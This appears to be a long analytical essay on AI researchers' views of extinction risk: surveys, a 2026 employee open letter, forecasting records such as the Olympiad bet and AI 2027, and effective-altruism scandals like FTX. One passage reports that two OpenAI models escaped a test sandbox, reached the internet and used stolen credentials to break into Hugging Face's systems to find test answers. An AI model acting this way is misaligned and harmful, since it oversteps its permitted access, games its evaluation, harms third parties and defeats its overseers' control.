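| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues call the figure for existential risk a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative dangers. But no single worry got more than 11%. Bias, a central concern of AI ethics, was only about one percentage point ahead of existential risk, and that does not show that AI researchers consider bias unimportant. The categories also split similar answers. A fear of losing control of a very advanced system might have been put under "existential risk", "alignment and control", "advanced AI" or "safety". The four together make up at most 11% of answers, and probably less, because one answer could count in up to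 three categories.

The higher figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The survey asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The median respondent gave 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. The mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. On more direct questions about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, between 41% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording.

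These answers are now three years old, but the median was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, so the arrival of ChatGPT did not make all respondents more worried.

### How 3% and 38% can both be right

The two teams surveyed different people, but their figures could hold for a single group. The table illustrates this with 100 invented researchers.

| Chance of extinction or something as bad | Researchers | What they name as their greatest worry |
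|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42 | Misuse, misinformation, jobs, bias and so on |
| 5% | 20 | The same |
| 10% | 28 | The same |
| 50% | 10 | Existential risk (3), alignment and control (4), advanced AI or safety in general (3) |

In AI Impacts' survey, researchers' median estimate of the risk was about 5% and the mean was about 8.8%. About 38% of them put it at 10% or more. But when researchers in the UCL survey were asked for their greatest worry, 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control.

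One of the 20 who say 5% might be an engineer who works on image recognition. She thinks AI will probably not wipe out humanity, but criminals already use it for fraud, so "misuse" is a natural answer for her. AI Impacts found something similar in its own survey, where 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than said so about any of the other ten scenarios.

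An effective altruist might tell this engineer that her priorities are wrong. A 5% chance that eight billion people die means 400 million expected deaths, far more than fraud is likely to cause. She could reply that she doesn't decide what to worry about by calculating expected deaths, or she might admit that she had never thought hard about the 5% figure and wouldn't bet on it.

### Are the probabilities worth anything?

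O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also object that the questions exclude other ways of thinking about risk, and that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two of AI safety's main donors, funded the survey.

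Katja Grace, who led the survey, had already answered many of these points in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which responds to an earlier report of the UCL results. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, so people had reasons to take part whether or not they cared about extinction. About 15% of those invited took part, compared with about 4% for UCL, and 95% of those who started finished. Grace says the survey team had little reason to please its donors, because much of their money went to respondents and funding for such work was easy to find.

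Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similar outcome was also 5%. People who had hardly considered the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote their views on it, so a few committed activists can't account for the 5%. But this result also supports the critics, because if people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer probably doesn't draw on much expertise.

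The forecasts also varied greatly with the question's wording. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The date for every *occupation* was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart.

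Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that even rough guesses can disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. That is a good answer to the claim, whether or not 5% is the right number, because most researchers could have entered zero if they thought the danger was absurd. The result does not depend on academics, since researchers in industry also had a median of at least 5%. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey by another team, in which 36% of 327 researchers in language processing agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

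Some of the same data supports the critics, however. In AI Impacts' survey, 55% of respondents said people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and researchers at companies were more likely than others to say the public worried too much. Many researchers apparently think the danger is real but most people who talk about it are confused.

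Both surveys are also relevant to the demographic claim, because they compare people from different backgrounds who do similar work. In the UCL survey, 8% of women named bias as their greatest worry, compared with 4% of men. AI Impacts found that women expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. These differences are what the critics would predict. But researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than the rest, which counts against the view that the fear is peculiar to privileged Westerners.

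### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

Some people in AI safety think other researchers are unconcerned because they have never learned the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for evidence of this in a survey of 111 people, most of them academics. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated", so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two opinions are compatible, since a person can take a danger seriously and still think others exaggerate it.

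Field also asked how well respondents knew various terms. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew a little.

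Respondents who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. "Scalable oversight", for example, means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than they are. Of respondents who knew the term, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises.

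The causation could easily run the other way. People who are worried about AI read about the danger and learn the terms, while people who think it is silly don't bother. Similarly, someone who thinks astrology is nonsense probably doesn't know its terms, and learning them won't change her mind.

Several of Field's results favour this second explanation. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Some of this link must come from the AI safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms because of their jobs. The published averages imply that only about seven safety researchers answered the questions about beliefs, along with 14 people from industry. If those seven scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and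 answers had a typical spread, they alone could produce a correlation of about −0.17, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion.

Few respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, but 51% agreed with the idea it names, that sufficiently advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Field's survey included an experiment to test whether reading about AI risk changed people's opinions. Participants read one of four short passages and then answered the questions about beliefs again. Three passages were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, Russell's explanation should have had some effect, but the experiment could have missed a moderate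 one. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, and the reading took less than five minutes, which is rarely enough to change someone's mind about the future of humanity.

The safety researchers also knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning, which supports the claim about practice a little. But Field recruited most of them through a summer fellowship in Cambridge, so they may have been near the start of their careers.

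A more informative study would test whether sceptics can explain the arguments accurately, rather than whether they know the terms, and would question the same people before and after a proper course. Until someone does that, people in AI safety have little basis for assuming that colleagues who disagree with them have not understood the arguments.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Surveys of published authors reach few of the people who build the most capable systems. Of the UCL respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. Both large surveys are also more than two years old, and AI has changed a lot since. Employees of AI companies gave a more recent view in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026.

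The letter says that leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and that AI systems could then improve faster than people can understand or control them. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" this work. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

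The letter followed an incident during an OpenAI test. Two models working on a set of cybersecurity problems broke out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face discovered and contained the intrusion before OpenAI connected it with the test.

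The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the letter's list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day the letter came out. The list had 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from other companies. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about the letter on 2 August.

These people know how AI works. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, the head of Anthropic's programming product and several people who work on pretraining. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that the speed of progress kept surprising her, however often she revised her predictions.

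Outsiders can infer little about what a person believes from a signature. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out how much the signatories disagree in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people have to coordinate to slow down the race in order "to survive". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that an attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.

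The list also doesn't show what share of the companies' employees agree. It leaves out people who read the letter and refused to sign, and people who never saw it. Some signatories are recruiters and sales staff, not engineers.

People at these companies may also have been worried about AI before they joined. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that he had dedicated his career to AI safety because he believed very capable AI could go "very well or very badly for humanity". Anthropic has presented itself as the cautious company since its founders left OpenAI, so an engineer who found talk of extinction ridiculous might prefer to work elsewhere. Its employees supplied 47% of the signatures. The letter shows that many people who build advanced AI worry about it, but not that building it made them worry. The 253 signatures from Google and Meta are probably better evidence that building AI causes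 worry than Anthropic's 533, since neither company was founded by people afraid of AI.

Signing carried little risk for most of the signatories. Anthropic's chief executive also signed, and OpenAI supported the letter's aim in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. A slowdown that applied to every company would also let each keep its position relative to the others. Even so, 267 of the first day's signatories withheld their names.

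### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter in July, announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development.

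Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", the usual suspicion when AI companies talk about extinction. He also gave up unvested stock by leaving Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026).

Coxon had worked at both companies and could see how they behaved when safety conflicted with speed. He is a good witness to that, although he saw only part of each company. His experience is much weaker support for his forecast that superhuman systems will arrive soon. Someone who trains models has useful knowledge for making such a forecast, but many equally experienced people have made different ones.

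Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not have a plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His reply is in some ways better evidence than the resignation, because he still worked there, led much of the relevant research, and had obvious reasons to say something more reassuring.

### Builders who are not afraid

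Some researchers who still reject the fear of extinction know as much about building neural networks as almost anyone who signed the letter. Yann LeCun put the probability below 1% in a 2023 post that Field cites. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning group, Google Brain, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Ng's comparison depends on the danger being far away. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that human-level AI was "too far away to be worth worrying about". A related objection is that current methods will never produce human-level AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of an AI association, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. One of Field's respondents complained that the same kind of extrapolation, applied to Moore's law, would predict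 transistors smaller than physics allows.

These objections have become weaker. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the letter that in four years AI had gone from understanding language to making breakthroughs in mathematics and performing "superhuman feats of software engineering". Progress could still stop short of what the pessimists expect, but there is now much less reason to think the subject can wait for decades.

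In a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also argued that people want to dominate others because they evolved to survive in competition. Machines did not evolve this way, they said, so an AI system would have no urge to take over unless its designers gave it one. Some of Field's respondents made similar arguments. One wrote that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives".

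People who believe in instrumental convergence reply that no such urge is necessary, since staying switched on helps with almost any task. The break-in at Hugging Face offers some support for this. OpenAI's models were trying to solve a test, and getting access to the internet and other people's passwords helped them do it. As far as anyone knows, the models had no desire for power.

But LeCun's side can also point out that OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the more capable of the two models, an internal prototype, and that there is no report that it resisted. A third of Field's respondents thought that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, and in this case OpenAI was able to.

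Another group of sceptics is more worried about the people who control AI than about AI itself. One UCL respondent was afraid of criminals, armies and "profit-hungry corporations" using much less intelligent AI, not of a superintelligent system going rogue. This researcher would count as unconcerned in a survey about extinction, but might well support much stricter control of AI companies than some of the letter's signatories.

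## Past predictions compared with what happened

Critics claim that people who have never built AI reason badly about it. If so, those people should also have predicted its progress less accurately than people who have built it. Only predictions with a date and a clear outcome can test this, and there are few of them. They give the critics some support. Yudkowsky's early forecasts were very wrong, and he was slow to recognise how far neural networks would go. But some of the most experienced AI scientists have made errors just as large.

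### Yudkowsky's early record

In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would probably destroy humanity unless a superintelligence came first. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he proposed to finish a self-improving AI by 2010, or preferably 2005. He presented these dates as a deadline for finishing before more destructive technologies arrived, not as the most likely outcome. In a January 2002 email headed *Re: When Singularity?*, he did make a forecast, putting the singularity between 2005 and 2020 and more likely between 2008 and 2015. He later explained that the narrower range was his actual guess, and that he had widened it until dates outside the wider range seemed unlikely.

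Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who takes the danger from AI seriously, collected such examples in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He argued that newcomers should give Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom no more weight than the opinion of any other clever person who has studied the subject for years. Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full review would reflect better on Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has disowned his early writing, but Garfinkel found that when Yudkowsky discusses those years, he mostly explains why he took so long to see the danger and says little about the failed dates.

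Yudkowsky's doubts about neural networks are more relevant to the practice claim, because they concern engineering and he held them for longer. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?* (2008), he pointed out that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years. He also thought the older logic-based programs would fall short, even on a computer the size of the moon. In 2021 he still believed that general intelligence would need more than larger, deeper networks. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, he said it had passed the point where he had expected this approach to stop, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

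Few AI researchers expected much from neural networks in 2008, when reading handwritten digits was among their best achievements. Yudkowsky's defenders add that his main objection was to their safety, since nobody could tell what a trained network was doing. But Yudkowsky himself credits Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, with foreseeing that deep learning would work, and Amodei with foreseeing that larger networks would lead to GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both were building AI systems, and their foresight is the best evidence in the forecasting record for the practice claim. However, they became famous because the methods they chose worked, and engineers who chose other methods are harder to remember.

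### The debate with Hanson

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias about how suddenly advanced AI would change the world. They later published the exchange as a book, along with a live debate from 2011. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a few deep insights writing a program in a basement, which would then rewrite itself and become far more intelligent than its makers. When Hanson pressed him, he said that economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup> in just over a week. He argued that the instructions for building a person fit in less than a gigabyte, and that a small change in design separates people from chimpanzees, who do no science.

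Hanson thought AI would depend much more on computing power and accumulated knowledge, which no small team could gather quickly. Garfinkel judges that events have favoured Hanson, because the leading systems have needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. Yudkowsky claims that his own predictions did better. His claim has some support, since one general model can now write programs, essays and proofs, whereas Hanson expected progress to come from many specialised tools. Hanson also expected copies of scanned human brains to arrive before AI of this kind.

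Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what happens once AI can improve itself with little human help. Nobody has scored their debate point by point, and they stated hardly any of their views as probabilities. Hanson's predictions about how AI would reach its present abilities have been more accurate than Yudkowsky's, but that does not settle how fast AI will improve from here.

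### The Olympiad bet

Christiano expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky did. In November 2021 they looked for a disagreement that would be resolved soon, and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano recorded the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest would win gold. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

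In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

A *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Christiano scored (1 − 0.08)², or 0.85, and Yudkowsky scored (1 − 0.16)², or 0.71. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Yudkowsky was closer, but both men thought a gold medal was unlikely.

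One question can't show who is the better forecaster. If Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly the right probability, the AI would still have failed in 84 out of 100 such bets. Each time, Christiano would have got the better score, 0.006 to Yudkowsky's 0.026, despite making the worse forecast. Christiano first suggested that observers who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much if he won. A reader objected that this was far too strong, since neither man had spent much time on the question, and Christiano moved the suggestion to a footnote.

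Still, the result is hard to square with the claim that hands-on experience improves forecasts. Christiano had trained language models at OpenAI and had competed in the Olympiad himself, while Yudkowsky had done neither. Another reader thought that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%, which would help the critics, but none of those people had put a number on record. A play-money market on the same question swung widely at first, and one trader reported pushing it down from 58% to 40%. Even 40% would have given a much better score (0.36) than either man's. Members of the communities also took both sides of a second bet, described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, bet against AI winning.

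The wording of the bet mattered because, early in the discussion, Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant a system built before that summer's contest. Christiano asked for the stricter reading in a comment copied on a mirror of the market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, with a rule for deciding which problem that was. In 2024 a Google system solved problem 6, which only five contestants solved, but problem 3 counted as the hardest under the rule because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2025 problem 6 counted as the hardest, and both companies' systems failed to solve it.

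Christiano had written in advance that if he lost the bet, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were weak evidence about the pace of progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do. An easier or harder set of problems could have changed who won the bet, even with the same AI.

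### AI scientists and sceptics

Scientists with long experience of building AI have both overestimated and underestimated how fast it would progress. The table compares Yudkowsky's 2002 forecast with four of theirs, including forecasts by Herbert Simon, who helped found the field in the 1950s, and Hans Moravec, who built robots.

| Forecaster | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any human work within 20 years | Much too early |
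| Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputers with human abilities by about 2010 | Too early |
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | Singularity, most likely between 2008 and 2015 | Too early |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Too early; hospitals still needed them in 2021 |
| LeCun, 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that pushing a table moves the things on it | Wrong by 2023 |

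These predictions are famous partly because they failed, so the table can't be used to estimate how often AI scientists are right. It does show that some AI scientists made confident errors despite their practical experience. Moravec based his estimate on detailed work on the retina, yet he did about as badly as Yudkowsky. LeCun was an expert on the kind of system he was describing.

The fairest records come from people who make predictions regularly and grade every one. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investment firm Air Street Capital, made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025. By its own grading, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 failed. The report comes from outside the rationalist and effective altruist communities, but its record is hard to compare with theirs because its predictions carry no probabilities. A 48% success rate would be excellent if the predicted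 events were unlikely and poor if they were almost certain.

Some predictions by insiders can be checked soon. Anthropic has said that it expects "powerful AI", roughly a system with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel laureate in most fields, by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, from the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, puts the chance of this at about 6%, so here people who worry about AI expect slower progress than the company building it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted in 2024 that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, published in 2026, treats that prediction as unresolved and puts AI companies' revenue behind the pace he sketched.

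### Cotra's estimate from the brain

Effective altruists wanted forecasts more systematic than one person's hunch, and in 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, produced the most influential attempt. She estimated how much computing it would take to train a *transformative* system, one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from estimates of how much computing the human brain does and used several biological comparisons, including the computing a brain does while growing up and all the computing done by evolution. She then projected when somebody could afford to train such a system, allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Her median date was about 2050.

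The comparisons differ by many orders of magnitude, so the answer depends heavily on how much weight each gets. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers work so differently that we can learn almost nothing about one from the other. He compared the method to predicting a computer's electricity use from the energy a person burns.

Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, and the AI Prophecy Index, an anonymous ledger of forecasts, also records her shift towards earlier dates. Her original date, 2050, is still 24 years away, so it has not turned out wrong, but she no longer believes it. Her method treated computing power as the main driver of progress, at a time when Yudkowsky doubted that larger networks would be enough. She was closer to what happened on this question of how AI systems are built.

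### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its authors include Kokotajlo and Alexander. Kokotajlo was already known as a forecaster because in a 2021 essay he had anticipated models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on chip exports. Nearly a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks.

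In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized in detail the calculations behind AI 2027's forecast date. The calculations used METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a person would need. They started from 15-minute tasks that AI completed 80% of the time, and gave about 40% weight to a curve on which this length first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

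The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. However many there are, they never add up to more than 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the curve reaches infinity at that point, even if the AI starts with tasks that take a billionth of a second. titotal found no good evidence for this curve. He drew six curves that someone could defend with the same data, including one from the authors' own model, and their dates for superhuman programmers ranged from less than a year away to never.

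Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and agreed to correct them. They also admitted that a graph they had shared did not represent their model well. But they defended using judgement where there was no data, and said theirs was still the least bad model anyone had made. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, by a third party, thanks titotal for the work but finds that in places he demands too close a fit to past data.

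titotal is right that the curve was close to arbitrary, and a model with so many adjustable parts adds little to its authors' intuitions. Their intuitions have held up better than the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first months of the scenario with events and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected OpenAI's valuation to rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June, and it got there in October. They had predicted a score of 85% on a programming benchmark by the middle of the year, but the best model reached 74.5%. Revenue came in slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

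Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August. They also listed clear misses: China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, the labs were less secure than in the story, and the results of a survey they had chosen to measure public attention to AI had not changed.

The percentages depend on how the predictions are averaged. In February, averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power. The authors also graded their own predictions. The *AI 2027 Tracker* is an outside project, but it uses their grades as one of its reference points.

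A pace somewhat below 100% is roughly what the authors had expected. None of them had 2027 as a median date, and Lifland's median for a programmer better than any human was 2030. Their dates moved later during 2025, and then *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of programming went from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to the middle of 2030. It is sensible to revise a forecast as evidence comes in, but critics then have to pick one version to score. The scenario's most important claims, about superintelligence and what it does, are still untested.

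### The forecasting tournament

The best comparison between groups comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, as well as *superforecasters*, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests but mostly had no special knowledge of these subjects. They all answered the same questions and tried to persuade one another.

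By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
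| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by much more. The experts gave 8.6% on the Olympiad question, almost the same as Christiano's figure and well below Yudkowsky's. Their Brier score on that question would be 0.84, and the superforecasters' would be 0.95.

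Knowing about AI seems to have helped, which fits the practice claim. But the AI experts included people who study its dangers as well as people who build it, so the result doesn't show that engineering experience in particular helped. The experts may also just have expected faster change in everything. They did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, where progress was slow. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

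Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the questions with answers. Taken individually, neither beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, so a reader with no time to judge individuals might do better to use the median of a varied group than to follow whoever won the last bet.

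The tournament also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert said 3%, and the median superforecaster said 0.38%. The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on any of the long-term risks, so the short-term results gave outsiders little reason to favour higher or lower estimates.

A good record of predicting how fast AI will advance doesn't prove good judgement about its dangers. Yudkowsky's correct prediction about the Mathematical Olympiad was about what AI could do. His belief that AI will kill everyone also depends on what goals such systems will have and whether people can correct them, which a mathematics contest doesn't test. His failed dates don't settle the question either, because a person can be decades out about when a technology will arrive and still be right about what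 it will do. Nobody could score a forecast of extinction after it came true, so the most useful predictions would be about earlier signs, such as how often models resist correction in tests.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the experts put the chance of that at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

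## Case reports: fraud, abuse, violence and boardroom decisions

People who doubt that rationalists and effective altruists should have any say over AI usually cite a few episodes, the best known being the fraud at FTX, reports of sexual misconduct, breakdowns in small high-pressure groups, the killings linked to the Zizians, and the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. These episodes are evidence about leaders' judgement and whether anyone holds them to account, and so about their fitness to hold power, but not about whether advanced AI is dangerous, which depends on what the systems do.

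### The fraud at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried controlled FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies, and Alameda Research, a firm that traded for its owners' profit. FTX's software let Alameda withdraw far more than it had deposited, and Alameda used customers' money to repay lenders, buy stakes in other companies and make political donations. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX was about $8 billion short. A federal jury in New York convicted Bankman-Fried a year later on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

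Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that Sam Bankman-Fried had told her he would accept a coin toss that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it more than twice as good. If heads makes the world 2.1 times as good, each toss multiplies the expected value by 1.05 (half of 2.1), so a person who cares only about expected value should keep tossing. After ten tosses, the expected value has risen by 63%, but the chance that the world still exists is 1 in 1,024.

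Few effective altruists would take that bet, and MacAskill had written before the collapse that it is wrong to do harm even for the best outcome. At the sentencing, Kaplan said that what Bankman-Fried regretted was "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught". The testimony makes it plausible that a crude version of the movement's reasoning helped him justify the risks he took, though many people have stolen from their customers without reasoning about expected value.

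In March 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in Time that several of Alameda's early staff, many of them effective altruists, had fallen out with Bankman-Fried in 2018. They thought he was dishonest and kept dangerously poor records, and a large part of the staff left. According to Time, MacAskill, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who later ran the FTX Future Fund, had all heard such concerns by 2019. None of the former employees told Time that they had foreseen a fraud on this scale.

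MacAskill nevertheless recommended Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk in March 2022 as a possible partner in buying Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" The messages became public in the lawsuit over Musk's purchase.

Defenders point out that Sequoia, BlackRock and other professional investors also put money into FTX and noticed nothing. That is a fair answer to the claim that effective altruists should have detected the theft, but a weaker one to the complaint about 2018, because Sam Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had given the movement's leaders warnings that outside investors might never have heard. Those warnings were good reason not to vouch for him and to keep the movement's reputation separate from his, even though they didn't prove a crime.

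Effective Ventures, the movement's umbrella charity, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures published only a short summary, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders can't tell what its leaders did with the earlier warnings. MacAskill and Beckstead left its boards, and the charity decided to split its projects into independent organisations. A lawsuit against one should no longer threaten the others. But the split doesn't change how leaders respond to complaints about generous donors, and it isn't yet known whether that has improved.

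Rethink Priorities surveyed the effective altruism community in December 2022, a few weeks after FTX collapsed. Respondents' satisfaction with the community had fallen from 7.45 to 6.91 on a ten-point scale. Most still trusted the movement's organisations, but over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders. The true loss was probably larger, since people who had left in disgust were unlikely to fill in the survey.

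### Sexual misconduct

In February 2023 Alter reported in Time that seven women connected with effective altruism had described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Several said the overlap between work, housing and dating made it harder to refuse men or complain about them. These are accounts given to a reporter, not court findings. The men described range from prominent figures to people on the edge of the movement.

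One case is unusually clear because a trustee of Effective Ventures' British arm confirmed that he was the influential figure in one woman's account. He apologised and resigned. The Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, which hears complaints and can bar people from the movement's conferences, had known about the incident since 2021, and he had remained a trustee.

The movement had a complaints system before the scandal, and in this case the complaint reached it. But the team that received it worked for the same charity that the man helped to govern, which gave them an obvious reason to handle a complaint about him gently. The boards brought in an outside law firm to examine both his conduct and the team's response, which was the right remedy for that one case.

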